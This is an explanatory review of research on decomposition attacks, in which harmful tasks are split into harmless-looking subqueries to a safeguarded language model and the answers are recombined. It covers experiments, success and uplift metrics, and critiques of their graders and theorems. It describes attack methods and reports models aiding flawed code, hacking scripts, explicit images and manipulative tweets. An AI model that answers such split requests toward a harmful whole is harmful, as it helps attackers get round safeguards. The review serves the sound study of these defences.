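# Decomposition attacks on safeguarded language models: what the experiments show

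## What a decomposition attack is and how its success is measured

A decomposition attack uses a language model for a harmful task without asking it for anything that looks harmful. The attacker splits the task into smaller, harmless-looking requests, called *subqueries*, puts them to a capable model one at a time, and combines the answers elsewhere. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have two main protections against misuse. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and often add filters that check users' inputs and the model's outputs. A capable model with such protections is a *safeguarded model*. Many weaker models have hardly any protection, either because their developers trained them only lightly to refuse or because somebody later removed the refusals. Removing them is fairly easy when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone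 can download and alter it. These weaker models are *unrestricted models*. An attacker with access to both kinds can't get the task done by asking for it directly, because the safeguarded model refuses and the unrestricted model isn't capable enough. Sending the safeguarded model subqueries instead is a way around the refusal.

### Three jobs

A harmless example is somebody who wants to build a small robot that follows a line of tape across the floor, when the only engineer in town won't discuss robots. The builder can still ask, without mentioning a robot, how long a battery of a given size will run a given load, which motor turns a small wheel at walking pace, and how a light sensor distinguishes dark tape from a pale floor. Somebody still has to know at the start that the robot needs all three parts, and somebody has to fit them together afterwards.

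A decomposition attack has three steps: splitting the task, answering the subqueries and combining the answers. The safeguarded model answers the subqueries, but who does the other two steps varies. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tests a manual and an automated version. In the manual version, a person identifies a hard but harmless part of the task and an easy but harmful part, gives the hard part to the safeguarded model, and has an unrestricted model finish the work. In the automated version, the unrestricted model generates related harmless tasks, the safeguarded model solves them, and the unrestricted model then attempts the original task given those solutions.

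*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a loop. The attacker's model writes a batch of subqueries, the safeguarded model answers them, and the attacker's model adds the relevant information to its notes. It then uses those notes to write the next batch. The robot builder who learns that the motor draws more current than expected would ask about larger batteries in the second round. After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker's model answers the original question from the notes. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between the models in much the same way.

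A decomposition attack works somewhat differently when the safeguarded model is an agent, meaning a model that can act through software tools as well as write text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a set of 253 agent tasks built for decomposition attacks. In these tasks, no model has to combine anything at the end, because the effects of the separate actions add up in the computer system where the agent works.

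| Study | Who splits the task | Who answers | Who combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, manual version | A person | Safeguarded model | Unrestricted model |
| Jones and colleagues, automated version | Unrestricted model | Safeguarded model | Unrestricted model |
| Glukhov and colleagues | Small open-weight model | Larger model behind filters | The same small model |
| Brown and colleagues | Small open-weight model | Safeguarded model | The same small model |
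| Kothamasu and colleagues | GPT-4o, a capable commercial model | Safeguarded agent | Nobody; the effects accumulate |

Kothamasu and colleagues also give the most explicit conditions for a valid test task. The whole task must be harmful, it must take a sequence of steps, each subtask must be harmless when seen alone, and the whole must be too difficult for a weak unrestricted model to do directly, because otherwise there would be no reason to split it. In practice, the harmlessness of the subtasks is a matter of degree. When the team showed the subtasks, without their context, to three models built to flag harmful text, each model labelled about 97% of them harmless. The more subtasks a task has, the more likely it is that at least one will be flagged.

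### The composition argument

The theoretical case for the attack came before the experiments. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered a filter that checks one piece of text at a time against a set $P$ of permitted texts. If the text belongs to $P$, the filter lets it through unchanged; if not, it substitutes something permitted, such as a refusal. Now take a forbidden text $w$ that consists of parts $e_1, \dots, e_n$ arranged according to a structure $S$:

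$$w = S(\{e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n\}), \qquad w \notin P, \qquad e_i \in P \text{ for every } i.$$

A user who knows $S$ can request each $e_i$ in a separate conversation. The filter correctly passes each one, and the user assembles them into $w$. A better classifier would not help, because every text it examined was permitted. The developer could also forbid the parts, but they have ordinary uses (people buy batteries for many reasons), and forbidding each one makes the model less useful.

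The authors then push the argument to its limit. Suppose a filter permits only two different outputs. A user could still let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and in principle recover any text from the model bit by bit. They infer that a filter on outputs can guarantee safety only if it allows a single output, which would make the model useless. This extreme version needs a model that follows such instructions without error, and input filters loose enough to let the instructions in. (The same paper argues separately, from computability theory, that no algorithm can judge the behaviour of every program a model might write. The composition argument doesn't depend on that.)

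A decomposition attack assumes that the harmful whole has harmless parts which the model will supply, and for a great many tasks this seems plainly true. It also assumes that the filter judges each text alone. This second assumption is less secure, since it holds for many filters but not every possible one. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study "global" methods, which draw on several sources of information at once, though they expected composition to get past these too. In *Position* (2024), the version they published the following year, they point out that an attacker can spread subqueries over several accounts or several publicly available models, so that no single party holds the full set.

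The most important premise is that the user knows the structure $S$ and which parts to request. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet can, in a sense, supply any forbidden document, but only to a user who already has the document and can say which letter comes next, and that user learns nothing. How much an attacker gains depends on which part of the task is difficult. Harmless answers may help a great deal if the parts are hard and the plan is common knowledge, but very little if the plan is the hard part.

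The argument shows that checking outputs one at a time cannot *guarantee* safety. It does not show how often the attack succeeds, on which tasks, or how much skill the attacker needs. The 2023 paper gives a conceptual example but no success rates, and says the practical risk would need to be assessed case by case. The 2024 version adds that the focus was on worst cases, and that it was unclear whether the field wanted guarantees rather than empirical evidence that a system is safe enough.

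Later experiments also made the attacker's problem easier. The 2023 argument assumes a single model, so every part of the task has to be permissible. Jones and colleagues observe that an attacker with a second, unrestricted model can use it for harmful parts, provided they are easy. This opens more tasks to attack and spares the human user some of the splitting and combining. Glukhov and colleagues separately extended the theory, proving a trade-off between limiting what harmless answers reveal and keeping the model useful.

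### What separates it from a jailbreak

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a safeguarded model produce an answer its developer wants it to refuse. A decomposition attack can succeed without the safeguarded model producing any such answer, and in the pure case it produces none, which is why Jones and colleagues say that even a "perfectly aligned" model can contribute to harm. Glukhov and colleagues make the same distinction based on what the attacker wants. A jailbreaker wants to force out a particular kind of text, and anyone can check whether that text appeared. The other kind of attacker wants to work out a forbidden answer from permitted ones, and even a careful inspection of the model's replies may not reveal that this has happened.

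Two other techniques also involve splitting something up or proceeding by small steps, and it is easy to confuse them with decomposition.

One is splitting the wording inside a single prompt. For example, a user might ask a model that refuses to discuss robots to join "ro" to "bot" and then explain how to build the result. The request never contains the whole forbidden word, but it still contains the whole task, so a model that complies gives the answer it should have withheld, which makes this a jailbreak. Glukhov and colleagues mention earlier successes with this kind of string concatenation and discuss them under disguised text, separately from composition.

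The other is gradual escalation. A conversation begins innocently and each turn goes slightly further, until the model supplies something it would have refused at the start. A well-known example is Crescendo, which Brown and colleagues class as a multi-turn jailbreak and test as an alternative to decomposition. Escalation relies on the conversation's history, but decomposition doesn't have to. Kothamasu and colleagues specify that their subtasks need not share a conversation or retain anything from earlier turns. A step may use a file that an earlier step produced, but the agent doing that step does not have to know where the file came from.

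The distinction is harder to apply to agents. An agent's output is an action, and the last action in a series may complete the harm. Such cases still count as decomposition because no single instruction reveals the purpose. This criterion is less clear-cut than the one for text, since people may disagree about how much an instruction reveals.

### Attack success, refusal and uplift

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes. Older work on jailbreaks used the term more narrowly, for what Glukhov and colleagues describe as the share of attempts that force an explicitly forbidden output. A flawless decomposition attack would score zero by that measure. Studies of decomposition therefore measure what the attacker ends up with, and Brown and colleagues call this figure the misuse rate. What counts as completion differs from study to study, so the rates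 are not comparable. Jones and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a program met its specification. Brown and colleagues counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Kothamasu and colleagues wrote automatic checks on the state of the computer system and used a model as judge where those checks fell short.

The *refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model declines on safety grounds. It depends on which requests are counted, since a model may refuse nearly all of a set of harmful tasks but hardly any of the subqueries made from them. An attack can fail even when the model accepts every subquery, either because the model answers half of them wrongly or because the attacker's weaker model can't assemble the correct answers into a result.

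*Misuse uplift* is the difference the safeguarded model makes. Brown and colleagues define it, for a set of tasks $T$, as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the success rate under the attack and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the success rate of the unrestricted model on its own.

Uplift depends heavily on the second term, the unrestricted model's success rate on its own, as an invented example shows. Suppose a decomposition attack completes 45 of 100 harmful tasks, an attack success rate of 45%. If the unrestricted model completes 5 when asked once to do each task directly, uplift is 40 points. If it is instead allowed to split each task and answer its own subqueries, it completes 40, and uplift falls to 5 points. Most of the apparent 40-point gain therefore came from working in small steps, and the safeguarded model added little.

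| Baseline in the invented example | Unrestricted model alone | With the attack | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt per task | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| Splits the task and answers its own subqueries | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

This is why Jones and colleagues ran both baselines, one with a single attempt and one in which the same model does every job. A newer open-weight model also raises the baseline, as would access to a search engine. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing at random already scores 25% on average.

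The choice of tasks affects how much uplift an attack can show. If the unrestricted model can already do a task, an attack cannot show uplift on it, and Brown and colleagues found that many existing safety tests use such tasks. They therefore kept only questions that weak models usually got wrong. This is a sensible way to find out whether uplift is possible, but it guarantees a low baseline, so the result applies to the selected questions and not to harmful tasks in general.

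### Universal jailbreaks and safeguard testing

Developers have largely tested their safeguards against universal jailbreaks rather than decomposition attacks. A *universal jailbreak* is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explain why this worries them more than an isolated lapse. They reason that someone without expertise who wanted to make a weapon would need detailed help at many steps and could not tell good advice from bad, so only a method that worked reliably at every step would be enough. They invited 405 people to try to make a model guarded by filters answer ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.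 Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present a more efficient successor also aimed at universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists finding them as its first objective.

A decomposition attack doesn't require a jailbreak, universal or otherwise. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argues that serious attackers would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and that they would probably need jailbreaks because the safeguards block such guidance. This inference about jailbreaks holds only if attackers can't get enough useful guidance from permitted answers. If they can, a system could pass every test for universal jailbreaks and still help them. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance, but that is a separate gap, since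 a decomposition attack may involve many queries. The filters might still stop real attempts, because they may block subqueries that come too close to a dangerous subject. The requirements that Sharma and colleagues set out for a novice also apply here. The assembled answer must be complete, detailed and correct, and the model that assembles it is usually the weaker one.

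## Pairing a safeguarded model with a weaker unrestricted one

The most direct way to test a decomposition attack is to give the same harmful tasks to a safeguarded model, to an unrestricted model, and to the two working together. Jones and colleagues did this in April and May 2024 with four kinds of task: code with a hidden flaw, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. Their safeguarded models were OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 and the three sizes of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest). They paired these with six weaker open-weight models. Attackers now have better models of both kinds, so the individual percentages are of little use for judging current systems, but the comparisons between pairs and single models remain more informative.

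### How the test defines an attacker

The attacker has a set of models and a test $r$, where $r(o) = 1$ if an output $o$ is the harmful result the attacker wants and $r(o) = 0$ otherwise. At each turn, the attacker looks over all the earlier prompts and outputs, picks a model and sends it a new prompt. The attacker wins if an output passes the test within a fixed number of turns, and loses otherwise. If the set contains only one model, this is ordinary misuse of that model.

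Jones and colleagues note that someone who could write the harmful output unaided could have any model copy it out, and this would always count as a successful attack. The setup therefore only makes sense for attackers with limits. One such attacker wants to automate the misuse and has to choose a single strategy in advance. Another faces models so capable that no human could do the work instead. The experiments mostly represent the automating attacker, who follows the same fixed steps on every task. Jones and colleagues regard their success rates as a lower bound on what pairs of models can do, since an attacker could also let the weaker model query the stronger one repeatedly, or train it to query more effectively.

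The word "safe" in the paper's title also has a narrow meaning. In the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Jones and colleagues call a model safe with respect to a task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself, for whatever reason. They reject the more familiar definition, that a safe model always refuses to produce harmful output. They note that a spell-checker would fail that test, while a powerful new model that refuses reliably would pass it even if it made today's open-weight models far more dangerous. By their own definition, though, two of the weaker models weren't safe on the first set of tasks, because they completed about a quarter of those tasks alone.

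### Code with a hidden flaw

In the first experiment, the attacker wanted a program that did an ordinary job but contained a deliberate security flaw, of the kind somebody might try to slip into a shared software project. Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems and named three possible flaws for each, for a total of 300 cases. In the paired condition, a Claude model wrote a normal program, and the weaker model then edited the flaw into it. An attempt counted as a success if GPT-4 judged that the program both did its job and contained the flaw.

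Each model also attempted the cases alone, once from a single request and once by splitting the task. In the split attempt, called the same-model baseline, the model wrote the normal program and then edited the flaw into it.

| Weaker model | Alone, single request | Alone, splitting | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus | Weaker model's refusals when paired with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
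| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 39.0% | 39.3% | 42.7% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 31.3% | 0.0% |

The main result comes from pairing Llama 2 70B, the largest of three models from Meta, with Claude 3 Opus. Together they succeeded in 42.7% of cases, while neither succeeded in more than 3.3% alone. Opus alone scored zero because it refused every request. Llama 2 70B failed mainly because it couldn't write programs of the required standard. It refused 46.3% of the single requests, but when it worked in two steps it refused only 3.0% and still almost never succeeded. When given a good program to start from, it could add the flaw. A decomposition attack needs a task like this one, in which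 the difficult part is harmless and the weaker model can do the harmful part.

### Why the gain varies so much

Llama 2 70B gained 39 points over the better of its two baselines. Other pairs gained much less by the same measure. Mistral 7B rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Opus, a gain of about 25 points. Mixtral, a larger model also made by Mistral AI, rose from 25.3% to 31.3%, a gain of 6 points.

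Much of the difference in gains comes from how each model performed without Claude. The two Mistral models almost never refused and could already write many of the programs. An attacker with Mistral 7B therefore gains less from Claude than one with Llama 2 70B, despite ending up with a higher success rate.

The weaker model also has to be willing and able to finish the job. The two smaller Llama models kept most of their safety training, and "unrestricted" is a generous description of them. Llama 2 13B declined to edit in 84% of cases even with Opus's program in front of it, which is why it did worse than its smaller sibling. Among the few scripts it did produce, about a quarter succeeded. (The researchers counted as a refusal any reply that did not open like a Python script, so these figures may include some replies that merely began with a sentence of explanation.)

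Neither explanation accounts for the gap between Mistral 7B and Mixtral, which started at the same level and refused equally rarely. Perhaps Mixtral did more damage to the working program while editing it, but Jones and colleagues don't investigate this. Mixtral's 6-point difference may also be partly due to chance. The published error bars, one standard deviation each, are 2.5 points on the baseline and 2.7 on the pair, so the difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the 300 cases come from only 100 problems.

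Splitting the task lowered both models' success rates when they worked alone. Mistral 7B's rate fell from 24.3% to 17.0% when it wrote the program and then edited it, and Mixtral's fell from 25.3% to 16.3%. Against this lower baseline, Mixtral's uplift would be 15 points instead of 6. The higher baseline is fairer because an attacker would use whichever solo method worked better.

### Explicit images

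The second experiment applied the same manual split to image generation. DALL-E 3 made a realistic picture of clothed adults doing an activity, and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open-weight image generator, edited it to show them nude. There were three sets of 100 captions: ordinary activities, activities in impossible places such as outer space, and yoga on a beach. DALL-E 3 alone produced at most one acceptable image in any set.

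| Task | Weaker model alone, single request | Weaker model alone, splitting | Pair | Uplift over the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ordinary activities | 1.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% | 10.0 points |
| Images, impossible places | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 28.0 points |
| Images, yoga | 0.0% | 12.0% | 54.0% | 42.0 points |
| Hacking scripts, Mixtral with Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 10.7 points |
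| Hacking scripts, Mistral 7B with Sonnet | 2.3% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 3.9 points |
| Tweets, one simulated user | 47.3% | 68.0% | 71.7% | 3.7 points |
| Tweets, two simulated users | 17.7% | 25.3% | 33.7% | 8.4 points |

The researchers graded these images themselves for quality, the right activity and nudity, in shuffled order and without knowing how each image had been made. This is the only one of the four experiments with human graders, and it shows some of the largest gains. The three sets of images are not quite comparable, because the researchers adjusted the harmless captions to make the later edit easier for the impossible places and the yoga, but not for the ordinary activities. Some of the difference between 14% and 54% may therefore come from these adjustments.

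### Hacking scripts and tweets

For the other two kinds of task, the weaker model did the splitting by writing three related harmless tasks for each harmful one. This automated split is harder to get right than a manual one, because the harmless tasks may not contain what the attacker is missing.

The hacking test had 130 tasks, again written by Claude 3 Opus and graded by GPT-4. Mixtral succeeded on 14 of them with a single request, 11 when it split the task and answered its own questions, and 28 with help from Opus. Opus's help doubled the single-request success rate, but nearly four in five tasks still failed. Mistral 7B never succeeded on more than 6.2% of tasks with any partner. Jones and colleagues left out the Llama models because Claude's solutions were too long for them to process.

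Oddly, when Claude 3 Haiku did every step itself, its success rate rose from 3.8% with a single request to 10.8% with the task split up, and its refusal rate fell from 85% to 55%. The last step was still an open request for the hacking script, so including solved, harmless examples seems to have made the model comply more often. This is closer to a jailbreak than a decomposition attack, because the safeguarded model wrote the harmful script.

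In the tweet experiment, the attacker had to write three tweets that would make a given Twitter user think worse of a given American politician. The users were 100 accounts from a Russian disinformation operation, whose old posts were already public, and GPT-4 predicted how each would react. Mistral 7B produced successful tweets 47.3% of the time with a single request, 68.0% when it split the task and worked by itself, and 71.7% when it split the task with Claude 3 Opus. Of the gain of about 24 points, nearly 21 came from splitting and fewer than 4 from using Opus. Without the same-model baseline, the whole gain would have looked like uplift from Opus. When the tweets had to work on two users at once, Opus added 8.4 points to what splitting achieved. Jones and colleagues infer that a second model helps more on harder tasks. This is plausible, but it rests here on two comparisons, and the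 difference in the first is about the size of its standard error.

In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues write that pairs outperform single models "sometimes by a factor of ten". That figure is accurate for Llama 2 70B and for the pictures of impossible places. For the tweets to one user, the pair outperforms splitting alone by a factor of about 1.05.

The experiments do not show that decomposition was the best attack available in 2024. The researchers made only weak attempts to jailbreak the Claude models, and they concede that stronger jailbreaks might have beaten their model pairs on some tasks. They argue that decomposition would still work on a model that nobody could jailbreak.

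### How far to trust GPT-4 as a grader

GPT-4 graded the programs by reading them, and nobody ran them. Jones and colleagues say that having security experts label all 12,000 outputs of the first experiment would have cost too much, and admit that some of them struggled to judge correctness without a model's help. Their evidence that model graders agree with people comes from a different task. For the hacking scripts, they asked GPT-4 for one verdict on correctness, but also told it to consider whether the code would give somebody a useful start, which is a lower standard.

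The paper argues that a grader's mistakes should affect single models and pairs alike. GPT-4, the grader, was not among the tested models, so it did not grade its own output, and the attack was not tuned to its grades. The paper also notes that the same weaker model writes the final output in both conditions. That argument is weaker for the flawed programs, because the pair's output is an edited copy of something Claude wrote. If GPT-4 tends to mistake tidy code for working code, the pair's score would be inflated. Such a bias would have to be enormous to explain a rise from 3% to 43%, but a small one could explain Mixtral's 6-point rise. The image results also favored the pair, and no language model graded those.

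GPT-4 was both the audience for the tweets and the judge of them. The result shows that Mistral 7B, with some help, could write tweets that GPT-4 rated as likely to work on disinformation accounts. The experiment did not test whether they would have changed a real person's opinion.

### Changing only the model that answers

Jones and colleagues varied both models in the pair, whereas *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied only the model that answers the subqueries. The study used 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 fields ranging from biological weapons to cheating in exams. A version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed wrote five subqueries for each goal. Each of eight models answered every subquery in a separate session, in one to three sentences. The unrestricted Qwen model then combined each set of answers, under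 instructions to add nothing of its own. If it obeyed, differences between the final texts should come mainly from the answers.

The eight models were three sizes of Qwen3, three sizes of Gemma 3 (Google's open-weight family), the commercial model GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-Chat. Most are barely safeguarded by commercial standards, so the experiment tests how useful their answers are to an attacker more than it tests safeguards. Each model gave 3,000 answers, which Llama 3.1 70B sorted into hard refusals, which contain nothing useful; partial refusals, which decline but still give some relevant information; and answers without any refusal.

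| Answering model | Hard refusal | Partial refusal | No refusal | Mean score of the final texts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.20% | 1.23% | 98.57% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.73% | 4.47% | 94.80% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.17% | 4.10% | 94.73% | 0.961 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.87% | 3.50% | 94.63% | 0.915 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.20% | 11.20% | 85.60% | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.37% | 8.70% | 85.93% | 0.955 |
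| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.07% | 4.97% | 83.97% | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80% | 19.23% | 78.97% | 0.980 |

The models answered about 90% of the subqueries without any refusal. GPT-5.2 refused at least partly in 21% of its answers, more than any other model, but nearly all of these refusals were partial. DeepSeek-Chat refused less often, but its refusals were usually complete.

A partial refusal can still be useful to an attacker because the combining model needs only the information in the reply. Suppose the town engineer who won't discuss robots replies, "I can't help with a robot, but if you are working on a light switch, a sensor tells dark from pale like this." The builder still learns how the sensor works. In one example from Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 declined to assist a deception but then explained what legitimate practice in the same field has to get right, which was more informative than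 the answer of a small model that did not refuse. A hard refusal leaves the combining model without the information it requested. DeepSeek-Chat left about one question in nine unanswered on average, and Liao and colleagues think this is why its final texts did comparatively badly. They didn't test that explanation, for instance by deleting some of another model's answers to see whether its results also fell.

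### What a win rate measures

The experiment's main results compare answering models in pairs. For each goal, four language models each judged which of two final texts offered more practical help towards the goal, without knowing which answering model was behind each text. If at least three judges chose the same text, the model behind it won that goal. Otherwise, the goal was not counted. A model's win rate is the share of the counted goals that it won.

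Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to beat smaller ones. GPT-5.2 was competitive with the other strong models despite many partial refusals. DeepSeek-Chat did poorly against the two larger Qwen and two larger Gemma models.

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's text to an opponent's, not how often an attack succeeds. A model can win 90% of its comparisons even if none of the texts compared would let anyone carry out the harmful goal. Win rates also depend on the opponent, so they have no fixed zero.

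The judges also often disagreed. A majority emerged for between 73% and 97% of goals, depending on the pair of models, but this can be weak evidence of agreement because four judges tossing coins would reach a majority of at least three 62.5% of the time. When Qwen3 32B was compared with GPT-5.2, the judges were unanimous on 123 of the 600 goals, split three to one on 362, and reached no majority on 115. Coin tosses would give unanimity on 75. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at the level of chance, was 0.066 for this pair. It was roughly 0.35 to 0.42 for most of the Gemma comparisons, which is still modest. Liao and colleagues treat the low figure as a warning about the panel's reliability and decline to draw a definitive ranking from it.

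### Scores for single texts

In an appendix, Liao and colleagues had four judge models score each final text on its own. They used a published formula called StrongREJECT,

$$S = (1 - r)\,\frac{c + s - 2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 if the text is a refusal and 0 if it isn't, and $c$ and $s$ are ratings from 1 to 5 for how convincing and how specific it is. A text that refuses scores 0, one rated 4 on both counts scores 0.75, and one with top marks scores 1. The mean scores are in the last column of the table above.

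The mean scores rise with model size in both families, as the win rates do, but nearly all of them are close to the maximum. Depending on the judge, between 69% and 90% of the individual judgments were a perfect 1. Even the lowest mean score, for texts built from short answers by the tiny Qwen3 0.6B, was 0.845. Either the combining model filled the gaps from its own knowledge, despite its instructions, or the judges gave high marks to anything fluent and detailed. The scoring formula has no term for whether a text is correct. DeepSeek-Chat also scored slightly higher than Qwen3 8B, although it did worse when judges compared the two directly.

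The experiment also has no baseline like the one Jones and colleagues used. Liao and colleagues did not report how well the unrestricted model would do if asked for the harmful text directly, or if it answered its own subqueries. They state that neither of their measures shows the added risk over direct prompting, and that no human experts checked the scores. Without that baseline, we cannot calculate misuse uplift from this study. If the unrestricted model would have scored 0.8 alone, even GPT-5.2 added little by this measure.

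### A bound on the risk from combined answers

Liao and colleagues also offer a theorem about why better models might help such an attacker more. It compares two risks. $R_n$ is the probability that the combined output is harmful when the answers come from a model of size $n$. $R^*$ is the same probability when the answers come from an idealised source, the one a model would match exactly if it had unlimited capacity and had learned everything in its training data. The model's *excess loss* $\Delta_n$ says how far it still is from that source on questions it is allowed to answer. If the attacker asks $k$ such questions, then

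$$\left| R_n - R^* \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\,\Delta_n}{2}}.$$

The proof uses the fact that excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the source's answers and the model's. Because the attacker asks the questions in separate sessions, the answers are independent, and the divergences for $k$ questions add up to $k\Delta_n$. Combining the answers cannot increase this total, since processing two sets of data in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. Pinsker's inequality then implies that two distributions with divergence $D$ differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ in the probability of any event, including the event that the output is harmful.

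With five questions and an excess loss of 0.02, the bound is $\sqrt{5 \times 0.02 / 2} = \sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. If the idealised source would produce a harmful result half the time, the model's rate is between 28% and 72%. With an excess loss of 0.1, the bound is $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$, and the model's rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. With an excess loss of 0.4 or more, the bound is at least 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

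These values are also demanding because the theorem measures loss over a whole answer, not per token (a word or piece of a word). An answer of two or three sentences might have 60 tokens. To keep its total excess loss below 0.4, the model could average no more than about 0.007 per token. For long answers, the bound is likely to guarantee nothing. The authors don't estimate excess loss for any of the models in their main experiment.

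The theorem shows that if harmless-looking answers drawn from the training data would combine into something harmful, then a model that imitates the data closely enough carries the same risk. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that risk grows with size. The bound works in both directions, so a model that gets closer to the source could become less risky if it started above $R^*$. The theorem also assumes that larger models have no more excess loss than smaller ones. This is a normal assumption for models fresh from training on text, but developers then train commercial models to refuse some questions and to answer others in a particular style, which moves them away from the distribution in the theorem. Finally, the attacker has to fix all the questions beforehand, so the result doesn't cover the adaptive loop that Glukhov and colleagues described, in which each batch of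 subqueries depends on earlier answers.

### What is known about scale

To isolate the effect of size, Liao and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on ordinary web text and facts from 100 how-to articles, leaving out the instructions that those facts supported. Wider models, meaning models with larger internal representations, assigned higher probability to the missing instructions, which suggests that they could partly reconstruct the instructions from the facts.

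Larger models predict almost any text better, though, so much depends on the control, which the paper describes in two ways. The main text describes a second set of 100 instructions whose own supporting facts were also in the training data. It is hard to see why the first set should then be easier to recover. The appendix instead describes a second set of models, trained on facts from other articles and tested on the same instructions. Only this second design would show that having the right facts helped. The experiment is also far from demonstrating real risk. The authors prove that the probability of a harmful output is at least $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the model's total loss on one such output, but for a text of 100 tokens with a loss of 1 per token, this guarantees a probability of only about $4 \times 10^{-44}$.

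The best evidence on scale therefore comes from comparing models within a family. In the 2026 experiment, larger Qwen and Gemma models gave more useful answers even though they refused more often than the smallest ones, so fewer refusals cannot explain the trend. Developers may still have trained models of different sizes differently.

Jones and colleagues also concluded that misuse would increase as both kinds of model improve. Their figures support this more clearly for the weaker model. With Opus as the safeguarded model, replacing Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 70B raised the success rate on flawed code from 4.0% to 42.7%, largely because the bigger Llama rarely refused to make the edit. Replacing Haiku with the much more capable Opus, while keeping Llama 2 70B as the weaker model, raised it only from 39.0% to 42.7%, which is within the margin of error.

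## Tests that score answers to harmful questions

The highest success rates for splitting come from tests on collections of harmful requests assembled to test jailbreaks. In *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together*, Srivastav and Zhang (2025) tested six small or already old models on one such collection, AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts. In each test, a single model split the request into harmless-looking questions, answered them one at a time, and then wrote a full answer to the original request from its own notes. Another model, Mixtral 8x7B, judged whether the first model should have refused to write the result.

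| Model | Asked directly | Best of four other jailbreaks | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.46% | 87.82% | 94.62% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 26.35% | 92.69% | 92.69% |
| Vicuna 7B | 6.54% | 67.30% | 77.50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.23% | 83.84% | 93.85% |
| LLaVA 7B | 22.12% | 70.00% | 86.15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.03% | 80.76% | 95.38% |

Splitting exceeded 90% on four of the six models. Its lead over the best of the other jailbreaks ranged from nothing to 16 points.

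This is a jailbreak that uses splitting rather than a pure decomposition attack, because the safeguarded model sees the original request at the last step and writes the forbidden text itself. Srivastav and Zhang chose this design because, they argue, if an unrestricted model had done any of the work, its lack of refusals could have explained the success. Their result suggests that a model refuses less readily once it can see most of the work already done. Jones and colleagues saw something similar when Claude 3 Haiku wrote more hacking scripts after solving related harmless tasks.

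Other splitting methods have comparable rates. Srivastav and Zhang describe one that cuts the wording of a harmful question into fragments, sends them over several turns and has the model put them back together. Its rate averaged 93.76% over 189 harmful questions and five models, including GPT-4o. DrAttack, from 2024, is an early method of the same kind. Glukhov and colleagues class it as a way of splitting up the wording, but Brown and colleagues list it among decomposition attacks. Because researchers use "decomposition" for both kinds of method, a high rate reported for it may come from a test in which the target model saw the whole request.

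The rates also vary widely between studies. One earlier technique, which refers to the harmful content only indirectly, exceeded 90% on most of the leading models of 2024 but reached between 41% and 80% when Srivastav and Zhang ran it on AdvBench. Its inventors found that it works better on larger models, which may explain part of the drop, but the test sets and models also differed.

### Why easy questions can't show uplift

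A success on AdvBench means the model broke a rule. The judge didn't have to decide whether the answer was correct, or whether it told the attacker anything that a weaker model couldn't. Jones and colleagues used one of the six targets, Mistral 7B, as the *unrestricted* model in their pairs. Getting it to misbehave 95% of the time shows its safety training is weak, but an attacker gains little from a capability that anyone could already download.

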